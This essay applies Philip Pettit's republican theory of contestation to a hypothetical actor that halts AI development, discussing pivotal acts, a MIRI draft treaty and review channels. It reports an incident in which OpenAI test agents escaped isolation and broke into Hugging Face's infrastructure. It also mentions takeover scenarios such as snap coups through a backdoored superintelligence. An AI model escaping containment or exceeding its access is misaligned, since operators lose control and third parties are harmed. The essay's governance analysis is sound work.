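# How others could challenge the decisions of an actor that has halted AI development

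## The halting actor and the problem of unchecked power

A halting actor is a state, a coalition of states, a company or an AI system that has stopped everyone else from developing more advanced AI and can keep them stopped. No such actor exists. The idea comes from writers on AI risk who think somebody will have to stop AI development, by agreement or by force, before a careless developer builds a system that kills everyone. The halting actor would then decide which chips may run, which experiments count as dangerous, and when, if ever, the ban ends. People who disliked a decision could complain, but they could not build a rival AI, because the halt exists to prevent that.

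Political philosophers have long worried about this sort of power. The best-developed modern version of the worry is republicanism, which is unrelated to the American party and holds that a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. Its leading living defender is Philip Pettit.

### Why some writers want a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do, in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks that a powerful AGI built with the techniques available would almost certainly kill everyone. He also thinks that declining to build it would not remove the danger for long. The graphics chips that train AI systems are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy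 the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the big players hold back together, they delay the danger, but they end it only if progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole Earth. A cautious developer who builds a weak, harmless system doesn't prevent the danger either, since a less cautious one builds the strong system six months later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that the first developers who can control an AGI must use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building a lethal one. His usual example is burning every graphics chip in the world. He does not recommend this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power such an act would require.

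The meaning of "pivotal act" has since drifted. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on an AI risk forum, complains that most people picked up the phrase from context. It returns to the original definition, which is an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. In this report, the term means an action by one actor that ends the period in which others could build catastrophically dangerous AI.

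Yudkowsky also argues that no weak pivotal act exists. Anything strong enough to shut down every other AI project would be dangerous, and if a gentle method worked, people could use it today, before AGI. Mayer's *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. Every pivotal act that Mayer knows of has to end in some powerful controlling structure, even if it gives nobody much power at the start. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees with Yudkowsky about weak acts but disagrees about who should carry out a strong one. He thinks a process spread over many institutions would be safer than one laboratory planning to act alone, because such a plan damages relations between laboratories and militaries. A company that intends to wreck its competitors' hardware gives them good reason to fear it and race it.

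Ideas much less drastic than a halt now have support inside the industry. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories called in July 2026 for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing, like halting, needs somebody with the power to say no.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats computing power as the main point of control. The authorities limit who may hold large quantities of advanced chips, monitor what the chips are doing, or switch them off. Depending on how far AI has come, they may need to restrict research on algorithms too. If dangerous models already exist, a ban on training new ones comes too late, and the authorities have to police the use of existing ones. Even if the pivotal act itself is quick, enforcing the halt requires an administration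 that lasts for years. Factories keep making chips, so inspections have to continue, and somebody has to rule on cases such as a hospital that wants a bigger cluster or a mathematician whose result might speed up training.

### Why nobody is left to compete

Empires and monopolies usually face a competitor eventually, but a successful halt removes that prospect, at least in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a state that reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) first and uses it to stop all other AI programmes by force. According to the paper, this would make the state's dominance permanent.

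Strategists call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely, and warns that it is not at all clear this is possible. That doubt is reasonable, since a country with nuclear submarines may keep its influence however advanced another country's AI is. But a halting actor needs less power than this. It might be unable to dictate anyone's trade policy and still keep every large data centre under inspection. Nobody could then catch up in AI, because the ban covers the means of catching up. Foreign governments may also act on their fear of a decisive advantage well before anyone knows whether one is possible. In the worst case, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling", the leading country uses its advantage to undermine another country's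 survival.

### Four actors and the checks on them today

Courts, a legislature and, in a democracy, voters check a state's power at home, and other states check it from abroad with their armies, markets and alliances. A halt weakens the foreign checks, and the domestic ones do not represent people elsewhere whom the halt affects, such as a researcher in Nairobi, who has no vote in Washington or Beijing. The domestic checks might not last either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* raises the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system could subvert any existing political or military authority. Control might pass to an engineer who had planted a backdoor in the system.

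Members of a coalition can check one another by voting against a decision, withholding money, refusing to enforce it, or leaving. The European Commission, an unelected body with real power over states, gives some idea of how this works. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) lists what constrains it: committees of national experts, a parliament that can take back delegated powers, judicial review, and a Council that shares in making the law. Rost also reports that some critics consider these constraints inadequate because citizens have no effective way to contest the Commission's politics. Countries outside a halting coalition would have even less recourse. More generally, Pettit (2010) argues in *Legitimate International Institutions* that international agencies can dominate the states they regulate, much as states can dominate individuals.

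A company looks like the easiest of the four to check, because it has a government above it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It finished restoring them only on July 1, after it had trained a filter against the security bypass that worried officials. The order plainly worked as a check on the company, but there was no obvious check on the government's use of this power. The government never published the directive or stated its legal basis, and Anthropic, which thought the bypass was narrow and already known, could only ask for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

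More generally, Perez finds that only seven of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam contain binding requirements about stopping a system. Governments can check only companies that remain weaker than they are, and a company that had shut down everyone else's AI, including the state's own, would no longer be weaker.

An AI system can be constrained by its developer's controls and by the defences of whatever it attacks. Both partly failed in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents.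 Those agents were far less capable than a halting actor would be, but the episode shows that an operator can lose track of its own systems.

Rost argues that the ordinary checks on an authority fail together when it is a superintelligent system far more capable than its overseers, because transparency, questioning and sanctions all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance for themselves. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its officials and replace them, so one weak check leaves the others standing. Rost reaches this conclusion even while assuming that the system is trying to do its job and that a constitution lets humans override it. The argument is conceptual and has no data behind it, since no such system exists to study. Rost also allows that several superintelligent systems with different objectives might check one another better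 than people could check a single system.

### Domination and the locked whisky

Pettit uses the word "domination" for what is wrong with unchecked power. As *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) defines it, I dominate you in a choice to the extent that I can interfere in it intentionally without your permission or control. Besides force, interference includes removing one of your options, attaching a penalty to it, or misrepresenting it to you by lying, manipulating or bluffing. Misrepresentation matters for a halt because the actor may know far more than anyone else about which AI research is dangerous.

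Interference and domination can each occur without the other, as an example from Pettit shows. A drinker tells his spouse to lock away the whisky, and that evening he wants a glass and cannot have one. She has interfered with him, but she does not dominate him, because she acted on his instruction and he can overrule her. (*Digital Domination* (2025) quotes a shorter version, in which an alcoholic thanks the person who locked the cupboard.) If she locks it on her own judgment and he cannot get the key back whatever he says, she does dominate him. She would dominate him even if she left it open, provided she could lock it whenever she pleased. *Digital Domination* borrows Pettit's image of freedom, which requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less at will.

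A halting actor does not fit the spouse's role well, because most people under a halt never asked for it. The drinker escapes domination by being able to get the key back on request, but no halt could work if each laboratory could do the same. People would have to hold that control together. Pettit's requirement for states, as Rost quotes it, is "equally shared control" over those in power. Citizens of a democracy get part of that from elections, which let them replace the people who govern them. Hardly anyone could vote out a halting actor, which leaves what Pettit calls editorial control, the power to challenge decisions others have made and have them changed.

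On Pettit's account of freedom, even a benevolent halting actor would need checks on its power. He argues that people under a benevolent despot or colonial government still suffer domination, even if its laws protect them well from one another, because nothing constrains the ruler's good will. It could choose to treat them very badly tomorrow. Freedom, on this view, must be robust enough to survive a change of heart in the powerful. People pass his rough "eyeball test" if they can look others in the eye without reason to fear them or defer to them. For example, a chemist whose project the halting actor had approved three years in a row would have suffered no interference, but she would still have every reason to stay on good terms with the inspectors and to think twice before signing a letter that criticises them.

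### Would a friendly master be so bad?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow extended this reasoning to friendly superintelligence in 2023. He started from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we are lucky the machines might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow would not accept that outcome, though many people who worry about AI would. According to Morgan Luck, who wrote the published reply and summarizes Sparrow's argument in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Sparrow argues that we should want to be free and so should want nothing to dominate us. Even a friendly superintelligence could interfere in our choices without our having any control over it, so we should not want one to exist.

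Sparrow argues that a superintelligent AI that interfered only for our good would still be a dictator. It would not be enough for the AI to ask what we wanted and listen to the answer, because a government must also be "hostage to reason", meaning that its citizens can stop it when it fails to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow also doubts that designers could make an AI incapable of ever wanting to harm us, and doubts that a thing with such limits on its desires would count as an agent at all.

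Luck replies that Sparrow's reasons apply equally to God. God could also interfere in our lives without our control, and we could not overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, but many people who care about freedom do not hope this. Luck therefore rejects the first premise and argues that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons.

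He supports this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence makes humanity rich, and humanity grows decadent and frightened and sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. The slaughter goes ahead in the future where the AI cannot act against human interests, but in the other the AI can, and it stops us. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates us in it. He adds an everyday example from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some uncontrolled power over their children, because children would lose too much care and intimacy without it.

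Luck's second future is very nearly a halt, and defenders of a halting actor could use his argument. If the actor only ever prevented mass death, many people would accept its power, and it is hard to call them foolish. But it is difficult to find out whether that is all it does. Luck's God is perfectly good by definition, while states and companies are not, and Luck says he is not particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. The comparison with parents is also weaker than it looks, because children grow up, and until they do, a court can take them away from parents who abuse them. So Luck gives a reason to accept some domination, but no reason to stop checking on the actor that holds that power.

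Under Sparrow's test, people are free only under powers they could overthrow, which creates a dilemma for a halting actor. If any discontented state could topple it, it could not enforce a halt. If only a very broad alliance could topple it, it could perhaps enforce one, but any smaller group could only argue against its decisions. Luck quotes a less demanding standard from Samuel Arnold and John Harris, for whom power is arbitrary when no effective rules or procedures reliably constrain it in a way that gives the person under it some control. By that standard, a good enough procedure might keep people free even if they could not overthrow the actor. But procedures usually bind the powerful because someone could remove them if they ignored the result, and there may be no one who could remove a halting actor. It is unclear whether people could control such an actor if they could challenge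 its decisions but not replace it.

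## Pettit's account of control by challenge

Pettit thinks that voting is only part of how citizens control a government. In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) notes that political scientists now use "democracy" to mean a system in which competitive elections select the rulers, but that this purely electoral sense dates only from the middle of the nineteenth century. The original Greek word described a system in which citizens have a good deal of equal power. Pettit keeps that older goal and treats elections as one means to it. Another is the power to challenge decisions, which people might still have under an actor that has halted AI development.

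### Authors and editors

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, proposes that democracy should make a government act on "public reasons", whereas on the familiar view it lets a people impose its collective will. Public reasons are the considerations that everyone in a society accepts as relevant to arguments about policy, and expects everyone else to accept. Two villagers who disagree about a new road will probably agree that noise, cost and travel time matter, but neither will accept that it should be built because the minister's brother owns the land. People weigh public reasons differently, so the reasons rarely settle an argument on their own. But they can support a fair way of settling it, such as a vote among representatives, an impartial umpire or a lottery.

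A government that tries to follow public reasons can miss a policy they support, which Pettit calls a false negative, or adopt one they do not support, which he calls a false positive. False positives usually arise because a majority or a group of insiders has passed off its own interest as everybody's. Elections help mostly with false negatives, since politicians who want votes have a reason to look for policies that people would value. Elections do much less to prevent false positives, because a majority can vote for something that benefits only itself, and insiders can hide what they are doing. Pettit therefore wants anyone who thinks a decision fails to serve the common interest to be able to challenge it "with some prospect of success".

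Pettit compares the two powers to those of an author and an editor. Through elections, the people as a body have authorial control: they write the laws, or at least choose who writes them. As individuals and small groups, they have editorial control, which means they go through the laws and object to whatever should not be there. The idea is old. In the Roman republic, as its admirers described it, elected consuls proposed and carried out policy, but they had to persuade the senate, and the tribunes of the common people could veto them.

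The comparison with an editor also shows how a power of challenge can work when nobody is using it. An editor who rejects or rewrites an article exercises what Pettit calls interventional control. More often, the author has guessed what the editor would object to and left it out, which is inhibitory control. An editor who reads an article and lets it through unchanged has virtual control, and shares responsibility for the article because they could have stopped it. If a review body overturned five of a halting actor's decisions each year, its main effect would probably be on the thousands of others, which officials would write knowing that somebody might appeal.

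Virtual control is the easiest of these to fake. People share control of a decision if they could challenge it but see no need to. People who stay quiet because they are too frightened to complain, or think it pointless, do not share control, but outsiders can't tell the two groups apart by their silence. A halting actor that received no complaints might cite this as evidence of consent, so it would matter a great deal whether anyone had ever complained and won.

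In *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), Pettit gives people the power to call a decision into question and trigger an impartial review, but not to veto it. If everyone could block any decision they disliked, no government could raise a tax and no halt would last. The power to challenge partly solves the problem with the locked whisky. People under a halt can't each have the power to end it, but each of them could have the right to make the actor that controls it explain to a third party why it should continue.

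### What a challenge needs

Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives three conditions for people to be able to contest what a government does. First, there must be a basis for the challenge, which means that the government decides by weighing reasons and not simply by striking bargains between powerful interests, so someone with nothing to bargain with can still point out a bad argument. Second, there must be a voice, a way for people in every part of society to make their objections known. Third, there must be a forum that hears objections properly, so that those who lose can still believe they lost on the merits.

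The 2002 paper restates these conditions with some added detail. Society needs a stock of shared public reasons, which usually builds up over years of open debate. It needs transparency, so that people know what the government is doing and what justification it offers. Different groups must also trust that the forums are impartial. Pettit cites work by the psychologist Tom Tyler and colleagues, who found that people tend to accept a ruling when they think the process was impartial, whether or not they like the result.

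A national democracy with a free press may already have all of this. A halting actor that governed AI for the whole world would start with much less. Almost everyone would accept "this experiment could kill a great many people" as a relevant reason. Far fewer would accept "this experiment would help our rival catch up", so an actor with both motives could always cite the first. Trust would be even scarcer if the halt began with an attack on other countries' data centres.

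People can also argue with a decision-maker only if it is fairly consistent. This is why Pettit rejects government by constant referendum. Majority votes on connected questions can produce decisions that contradict one another even when every voter is consistent. An organised legislature can go back and repair these contradictions, but a large, shifting public cannot. A halting coalition could have the same trouble if its members voted on each case separately. They might vote that clusters above a certain size are dangerous, vote that a particular hospital's cluster is above that size, and still vote to approve it. If they refused a second hospital's application, that hospital would have no settled rule to appeal to.

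Pettit's 2000 chapter sorts the tools for meeting these conditions into procedural, consultative and appellate resources. Procedural resources are rules that bind decision-makers before anyone has complained, such as a duty to record their reasons or to govern by general laws. Consultative resources let people comment on a decision while it is still a proposal. Appellate resources let people go to a court, a tribunal or an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against public bodies) once the decision is made. Journals similarly publish guidelines and invite authors to ask about doubtful points, so that editors do not have to correct every submission line by line.

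Consultation is the easiest to manipulate, because well-organised lobbies respond more often and at greater length than others. To counter this, Pettit suggests the deliberative opinion poll, an idea from the political scientist James Fishkin. The organisers bring together a random sample of the population, perhaps three hundred people, to question experts and discuss the issue, and only then ask what they think. This might suit a halting actor well, since chip makers and AI developers would have far more to gain from lobbying it than the general public would.

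Much of the pressure Pettit has in mind is informal and comes from newspapers, demonstrations, opposition parties and campaigning organisations. He thinks campaigners on matters like health and the environment probably do more for ordinary people's power to challenge decisions than elected representatives do. More recently, Pettit (2024) described inspectorates, citizen assemblies and independent campaign groups as proxies that protest on the public's behalf. An actor that had halted AI development would presumably hear from such groups whether it wanted to or not, at least while the press stayed free.

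### When a say amounts to control

People can be heard without having control. An essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, explains how Pettit distinguishes influence from control. Someone with influence makes a difference to the outcome, while someone with control can also push it in the direction they want. A man who runs into the road waving his arms influences the traffic, but a police officer at the junction controls it. In *L'énigme démocratique* (2013), Pettit adds that popular control, as many theorists understand it, does not guarantee that a government is legitimate. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he describes the kind that would, which requires the people's influence over government to be individualized, unconditioned and efficacious.

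"Individualized" means that each person shares equally in the control. If the people held control only as a group, a permanent majority could control the government while a minority controlled nothing. Under a halt, a researcher in Nairobi might in theory have influence through the Kenyan government, but she would personally have none if that government never took up cases like hers or if the halting actor never listened to it.

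People's influence is "unconditioned" when it does not depend on the government, or anyone else, being willing to go along with it. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit 2019) gives a historical example. In 1766 the British parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, after the colonists complained. In the Declaratory Act it also claimed "full power and authority" to make laws binding them. The colonists had got the repeal they wanted, yet many were furious, because parliament had given way by choice and could choose differently the next year. An actor that halted AI development would be in the same position if it could close its complaints office whenever it liked, even if it upheld half of all complaints. In Pettit's view, people's readiness to resist a government that tries to take away their influence is ultimately what makes that influence unconditioned.

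Influence is "efficacious" if it is strong enough to shape what the government does. Pettit's rough test is whether people who lose can blame the loss on bad luck rather than on a hostile will working against them. A hospital that cannot have a bigger cluster because of a published limit on every hospital in the world can reasonably see that as bad luck, but not if the only hospitals that get exceptions are in the halting actor's own country.

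Pettit rejects putting a reliably good person in charge as a substitute for control by challenge. He had already rejected the benevolent despot, whose kindness might be a passing mood. In 2019 he considers a better candidate, the truly virtuous ruler, who would go on treating people well even when it was inconvenient. He still objects, because virtue can fade and even good people have weak moments, so everyone's liberty would depend on the ruler's virtue never failing. Pettit admits that this objection would lose its force against a ruler who could not stop being good, but he calls that idea fantastical. He also briefly considers a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens might wish. He dismisses it because no robot could keep the law up to date as technology and people's interests change, and because someone would still have to decide how to install it and how people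 could question it.

Pettit's argument matters if the actor that halts AI development is itself an AI system, since its designers might claim to have built the incorruptible ruler he thinks impossible. His doubt that such a ruler could keep up to date with what people want looks weaker for a system that can learn this. His other point still holds, because the designers would be asking everyone else to take their word that the system is incorruptible. If it were, it would lose little by letting outsiders check its decisions, and those checks would be the main way for anyone to find out.

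In the 2019 chapter, Pettit also argues that people do not owe general obedience to a government that meets the standard, but that if they object to its laws, they should do so within the system, which includes the ballot box, the courts, demonstrations and civil disobedience. Under an illegitimate government, they may try to replace the whole regime, provided that this would not do too much damage. If overthrowing an actor that has halted AI development would let a careless developer build something lethal, people might have good reason to leave even an illegitimate actor in place, though this would not make it legitimate.

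Civil disobedience would need some adjustment too. Usually, a protester openly breaks the law she objects to and accepts the punishment, but breaking a ban on dangerous training runs might cause the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent. Pettit allows a variant in which the protester breaks a different law and explains which one she is protesting against. For instance, a researcher could block the road outside the inspectorate.

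### Agencies that nobody elects

Most people affected by a halt would have roughly the same relationship to the actor imposing it as they now have to the World Trade Organization or the European Commission. In *Legitimate International Institutions*, Pettit asks what could make such agencies legitimate in their dealings with states. His answer relies on constraining their officials and opening the officials' reasons to challenge, and the 2002 paper had already described much of how this would work. The governments that found an agency write down its brief, which determines the reasons it may act on. They insist that it work openly and set up a body to hear complaints from governments or their citizens. Pettit thinks this could work better between states than within them, because there are only a couple of hundred governments and each is much harder to ignore than a single citizen.

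Pettit gives an example of how outside bodies can help people whose own government mistreats them. Until the mid-1990s the Australian state of Tasmania kept laws that discriminated against homosexuals, and a majority there appeared to support them. The Australian federal government had signed a United Nations convention that prohibited this kind of discrimination, which gave it the legal power to overrule Tasmania. A minority that kept losing at home won by appealing to an outside standard, but it took a federal government with authority over Tasmania to change the law. Pettit also quotes the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who thinks the European human rights system works by shaming governments, and only where free public opinion and independent courts can put pressure on them at home. There might be no higher authority that could overrule an actor that has halted AI development, and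 shame would work best on an actor that is itself a democracy.

Pettit is optimistic only about institutions that no single country or group of countries dominates. This condition excludes most kinds of actor that might halt AI development. A state that had bombed its rivals' data centres would clearly not meet it, and neither would a company or an AI system that answered to nobody. An agency created by treaty might meet it if nearly every country joined and none could run the agency alone.

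### Rule by the unelected

Several political theorists who share some of Pettit's worries about power think his solution gives too much of it to judges and experts. Nadia Urbinati, in *Unpolitical Democracy* (2010), objects that he models politics on the courtroom. In her view, this lets citizens react to decisions and judge them, but lowers the standing of the work parties and parliaments do in forming a common will. Richard Bellamy, in *Political Constitutionalism* (2007), argues that judges who can strike down laws are themselves an unchecked power. They disagree about rights as much as everyone else does, and settle their disagreements by majority vote among themselves. Bellamy would rather give each citizen an equal vote and let parties compete. John McCormick, in *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), argues that elections and courts both favour the wealthy, and that ordinary people need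 their own offices, modelled on the Roman tribunes, with members drawn by lot and the power to block decisions. White (2014), who compares McCormick's theory with Pettit's, also thinks that capitalist societies always run some risk of oligarchy.

In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) answers the general complaint that giving decisions to unelected bodies is undemocratic. He concedes the point if democracy means enforcing the people's collective will, but argues that some of these bodies are necessary if it means making government follow public reasons. Politicians who draw electoral boundaries will draw them to suit themselves, so many countries leave the job to a commission. The body that hears a complaint about a law also has to be separate from the people who passed it, or those who complained wouldn't trust the result. In his 2024 notes, Pettit gives the same reason for not electing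 such officials, since campaigning for votes would give them motives that conflict with the job.

Pettit also worries about what elections do to policy when people are frightened. In the 1988 American presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis over a terrible crime a prisoner had committed while on temporary release. The state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere, but Dukakis looked soft and arguably lost the initiative in the election. Pettit would leave sentencing guidelines to a commission that looks at overall results. AI policy could easily go wrong in the same way, since one dramatic accident might lead to rules that do nothing for safety.

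This reply is convincing about electoral boundaries but less so about sentencing, where people disagree about what punishment is for as well as about what works. Most decisions under a halt would be like sentencing. How much risk of catastrophe to accept for a cure for some disease is a value judgement, and an expert panel would make it according to its members' own values. Those members would probably come from the few laboratories and institutes that understand the technology. Pettit's model guards against this because parliament keeps ultimate control of the commissions at arm's length and can take the job back. The review bodies of a halting actor would answer to no parliament, except perhaps one that represented only the people of a particular country.

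Pettit and McCormick are closer in practice than their arguments suggest. Pettit says that no particular institution is sacred, and that only evidence can show whether courts, assemblies or something else works best. He likes deliberative polls, and McCormick wants offices filled by lot, so both would probably accept randomly chosen citizens on a body that reviewed a halt. They differ over whether those citizens should only advise or have a veto.

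### An editor without an author

A more basic difficulty is that Pettit never recommends editorial control as a complete substitute for authorial control. In his account of national democracy, elections produce the policies that people then challenge. They also hold politicians to their promises, keep any clique from holding power permanently, and give the country a government coherent enough to argue with. Nearly everyone governed by a halting actor would have only the ability to challenge its decisions.

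Pettit thinks international bodies can manage without elections because other arrangements serve the same purpose. National governments look for projects that benefit them all and monitor those projects. Officials serve limited terms, so no clique becomes entrenched. These substitutes work tolerably well for a treaty agency. They mostly fail for a single state, because other governments did not set its brief and cannot shorten its leaders' terms. For an AI system, even the idea of a term of office is unclear.

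The loss would show up mainly as false negatives. An editor can strike out a bad article but can't make anyone write a good one. Suppose that after fifteen years researchers find a safe way to build the systems the halt forbids, and the halting actor does nothing. Everyone might be missing out on enormous benefits, but there would be no decision to appeal against.

Making inaction count as a decision could repair part of this. The rules could require the actor to answer every application by a fixed date, and to renew the whole ban every few years with fresh reasons. Silence would then count as a refusal or a renewal, and people could challenge either. Pettit allows for this when he says that editors who negotiate over a text can become something like its co-authors. Public pressure can also sometimes produce new policy without an election. Pettit cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who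 found that Victorian Britain improved conditions in factories and on emigrant ships because governments feared public outrage, not because voters had elected reformers.

But somebody has to write those rules, and writing them is an act of authorship. Once the halt is in place, the actor has little reason to agree to deadlines it doesn't want, so the best time to obtain them is beforehand, while it still needs other countries' chips, money or consent. People who could never vote on the actor's decisions might still help write its founding rules through their governments.

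Elections also give challenges much of their force, since a prime minister who ignored the courts would risk losing office. Something else would have to make a halting actor comply, such as coalition members who could leave or rivals who kept some power.

### The four parts of a channel

Pettit's three conditions from 1997, a basis, a voice and a forum for challenge, carry over to a halt with one addition. The basis becomes disclosed reasons, meaning that the actor says what it decided and why, in terms that others can test. The voice becomes standing, the recognised right of a particular person, company or state to bring a challenge. The forum becomes a review body that does not belong to the actor. Pettit expects a good forum to get results as well as listen, which is a fair assumption in a country with working courts but not with a halting actor. A remedy is therefore a separate, fourth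 condition. It is whatever a successful challenger gets, such as a reversal, a fresh decision, compensation or a changed rule. A route that meets all four conditions is a complete channel.

It can be hard to tell from outside which part is missing. A hospital that is refused without reasons may have the right to appeal to a fair panel, but it has to guess what to argue. Anthropic had much the same problem when it was ordered, without explanation, to cut off its foreign users. If the hospital gets full reasons but only states may bring a case, it has to persuade its own government, which may care more about other favours it wants from the halting actor. A panel that the actor can dismiss might hear every case and always find for the actor. And if the panel is independent and the hospital wins, the actor may still ignore the ruling and keep the cluster switched off.

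In that last case the actor would also lose its reason to be careful. Officials write defensible decisions when they expect bad ones to be overturned. If they learn that rulings change nothing, the hospital loses its cluster, and everyone who never appealed loses the protection that the threat of an appeal gave them.

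## What a halt leaves to decide, and who may object under existing drafts

Most challenges to a halt would concern the thousands of decisions involved in running it. These decisions differ a good deal in how much lasting harm a mistake would do and in whether anyone could check them in time.

| Decision | Who bears it | Is a mistake reversible? | Can review come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | AI developers and the people who would use what they build | If the limit is too strict, yes, apart from lost time. If it is too loose, perhaps not | Yes, except in an emergency |
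| Approving or refusing one project | The applicant and whoever the project would help, or everyone if it is dangerous | A refusal, usually. An approval, perhaps not | Yes, since nothing has started |
| Banning a research topic | Researchers, their students and neighbouring fields | Partly, because people leave a forbidden field and skills fade | Usually |
| Inspecting a site | The operator and its government | No, because inspectors cannot forget a secret | Hardly, because a warning gives people time to hide things |
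| Punishing people | Researchers and companies | A fine, yes. Years in prison, no | Yes |
| Imposing sanctions or using force | Whole countries, and people who live near a target | Sanctions, mostly. Deaths, no | Only if the threat develops slowly |
| Using AI itself | Everyone outside the actor | Perhaps not, if the actor uses it to entrench its power | Only if outsiders know about it |
| Ending or continuing the halt | Everyone, including people not yet born | Ending too early, perhaps not. Continuing too long, yes, except for those who died waiting for a cure | Yes |

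The actor can usually make two kinds of mistake, forbidding something harmless or allowing something lethal. People can recover from most mistakes of the first kind, but perhaps not from the worst of the second. This gives a halting actor a decent argument for refusing whenever it is in doubt. But the same argument works against any project, since nobody can prove that a project is perfectly safe. A reviewer would therefore have to ask how likely the danger is and what people would lose if the project were refused.

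Applicants who are refused know about it and have every reason to appeal, but most of the people whom a wrong approval might kill will never hear of the application. If only applicants could appeal, the appeals would push the actor towards permitting more, and supporters of a halt could fairly object to that. Letting outsiders challenge approvals as well would help.

### Two governments with a veto each

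The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They think the halt might have to last for decades. In Article I, each member promises not to build artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members also promise to stop anyone within their borders from working towards it.

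Article III gives control of the agreement to an Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing projects and defining forbidden research. The Council appoints the body's Director-General and can recall them. The Council can act only if its members agree, and any member can veto a decision of the technical body. Other powerful states might join the Council later, though MIRI's *Summary* describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just these two.

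The halting actor would therefore be two rivals that check each other, and in some ways the check looks strong. The American government could not raise the limits for its own companies without Chinese consent, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments. Each government's intelligence agencies would also keep watching the other. The obvious gap is that "challenge inspections", which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites, need the consent of the whole Council, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory.

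Everyone else would get less out of this arrangement. Whenever the two governments agreed, a third country would in effect face a single actor. They might agree fairly often about third countries, since both lead in AI and neither gains much from a new competitor. If they disagreed, the existing rule would stay in place, however badly it suited anyone else. The Council may invite other states of its choosing to join its debates, but they have no vote.

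If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research without going through the two governments. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This is sensible because someone has to defend an emergency rule to keep it in force. But the agreement doesn't prevent a Director-General from reissuing the same rule on day thirty-one, and it offers no compensation to a laboratory that has to stop work in the meantime.

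### A university asks for permission

Take an invented case. A university in Nairobi wants to train a model that spots crop diseases in satellite pictures. The training run would take 5 × 10²² floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are the basic sums that chips do. Under Articles II and IV, anyone may do a run of less than 10²² FLOP without asking. Nobody may do one of more than 10²⁴, which is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Anything in between needs permission. (The ceiling is lower, at 10²³, for further training of models that existed before the agreement.)

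The university's run falls in the middle band. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, could do it in about five weeks. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to what a well-funded university lab might have. Under Article V, anyone with a larger cluster must keep it in a monitored facility. Under Articles VI and VII, the coalition tracks new chips from the factory onwards, and owners of monitored chips must switch them off if inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing.

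Kenya has joined the agreement, so its government sends the technical body the code, the data and the estimated size of the run. An American and a Chinese inspector travel to Nairobi, because the run needs written approval from both. But the team has invented a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers as it learns), which isn't on the technical body's list of approved techniques. The American inspector doesn't mind, but the Chinese inspector refuses to approve the run.

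The refusal might well be right, because an optimiser that reduces the computation needed to train a crop-disease model might do the same for a general-purpose model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a run of 10²² FLOP could do what would have taken 9 × 10²² at the start. The thresholds would permit increasingly dangerous models unless the coalition lowered them or kept new methods out of use.

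Requiring two approvals also makes refusal more likely. If the inspectors' errors were independent and each missed one dangerous run in ten, both would miss only one in a hundred, but if each wrongly refused one safe run in ten, applicants would lose nineteen safe runs in a hundred. The real figures would differ, not least because both inspectors work from the same list. Still, anyone who thinks a single dangerous run could kill everybody would probably accept this trade.

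### Nowhere to appeal

The university has several ways to respond, but the draft does not include an appeal against an inspector's refusal.

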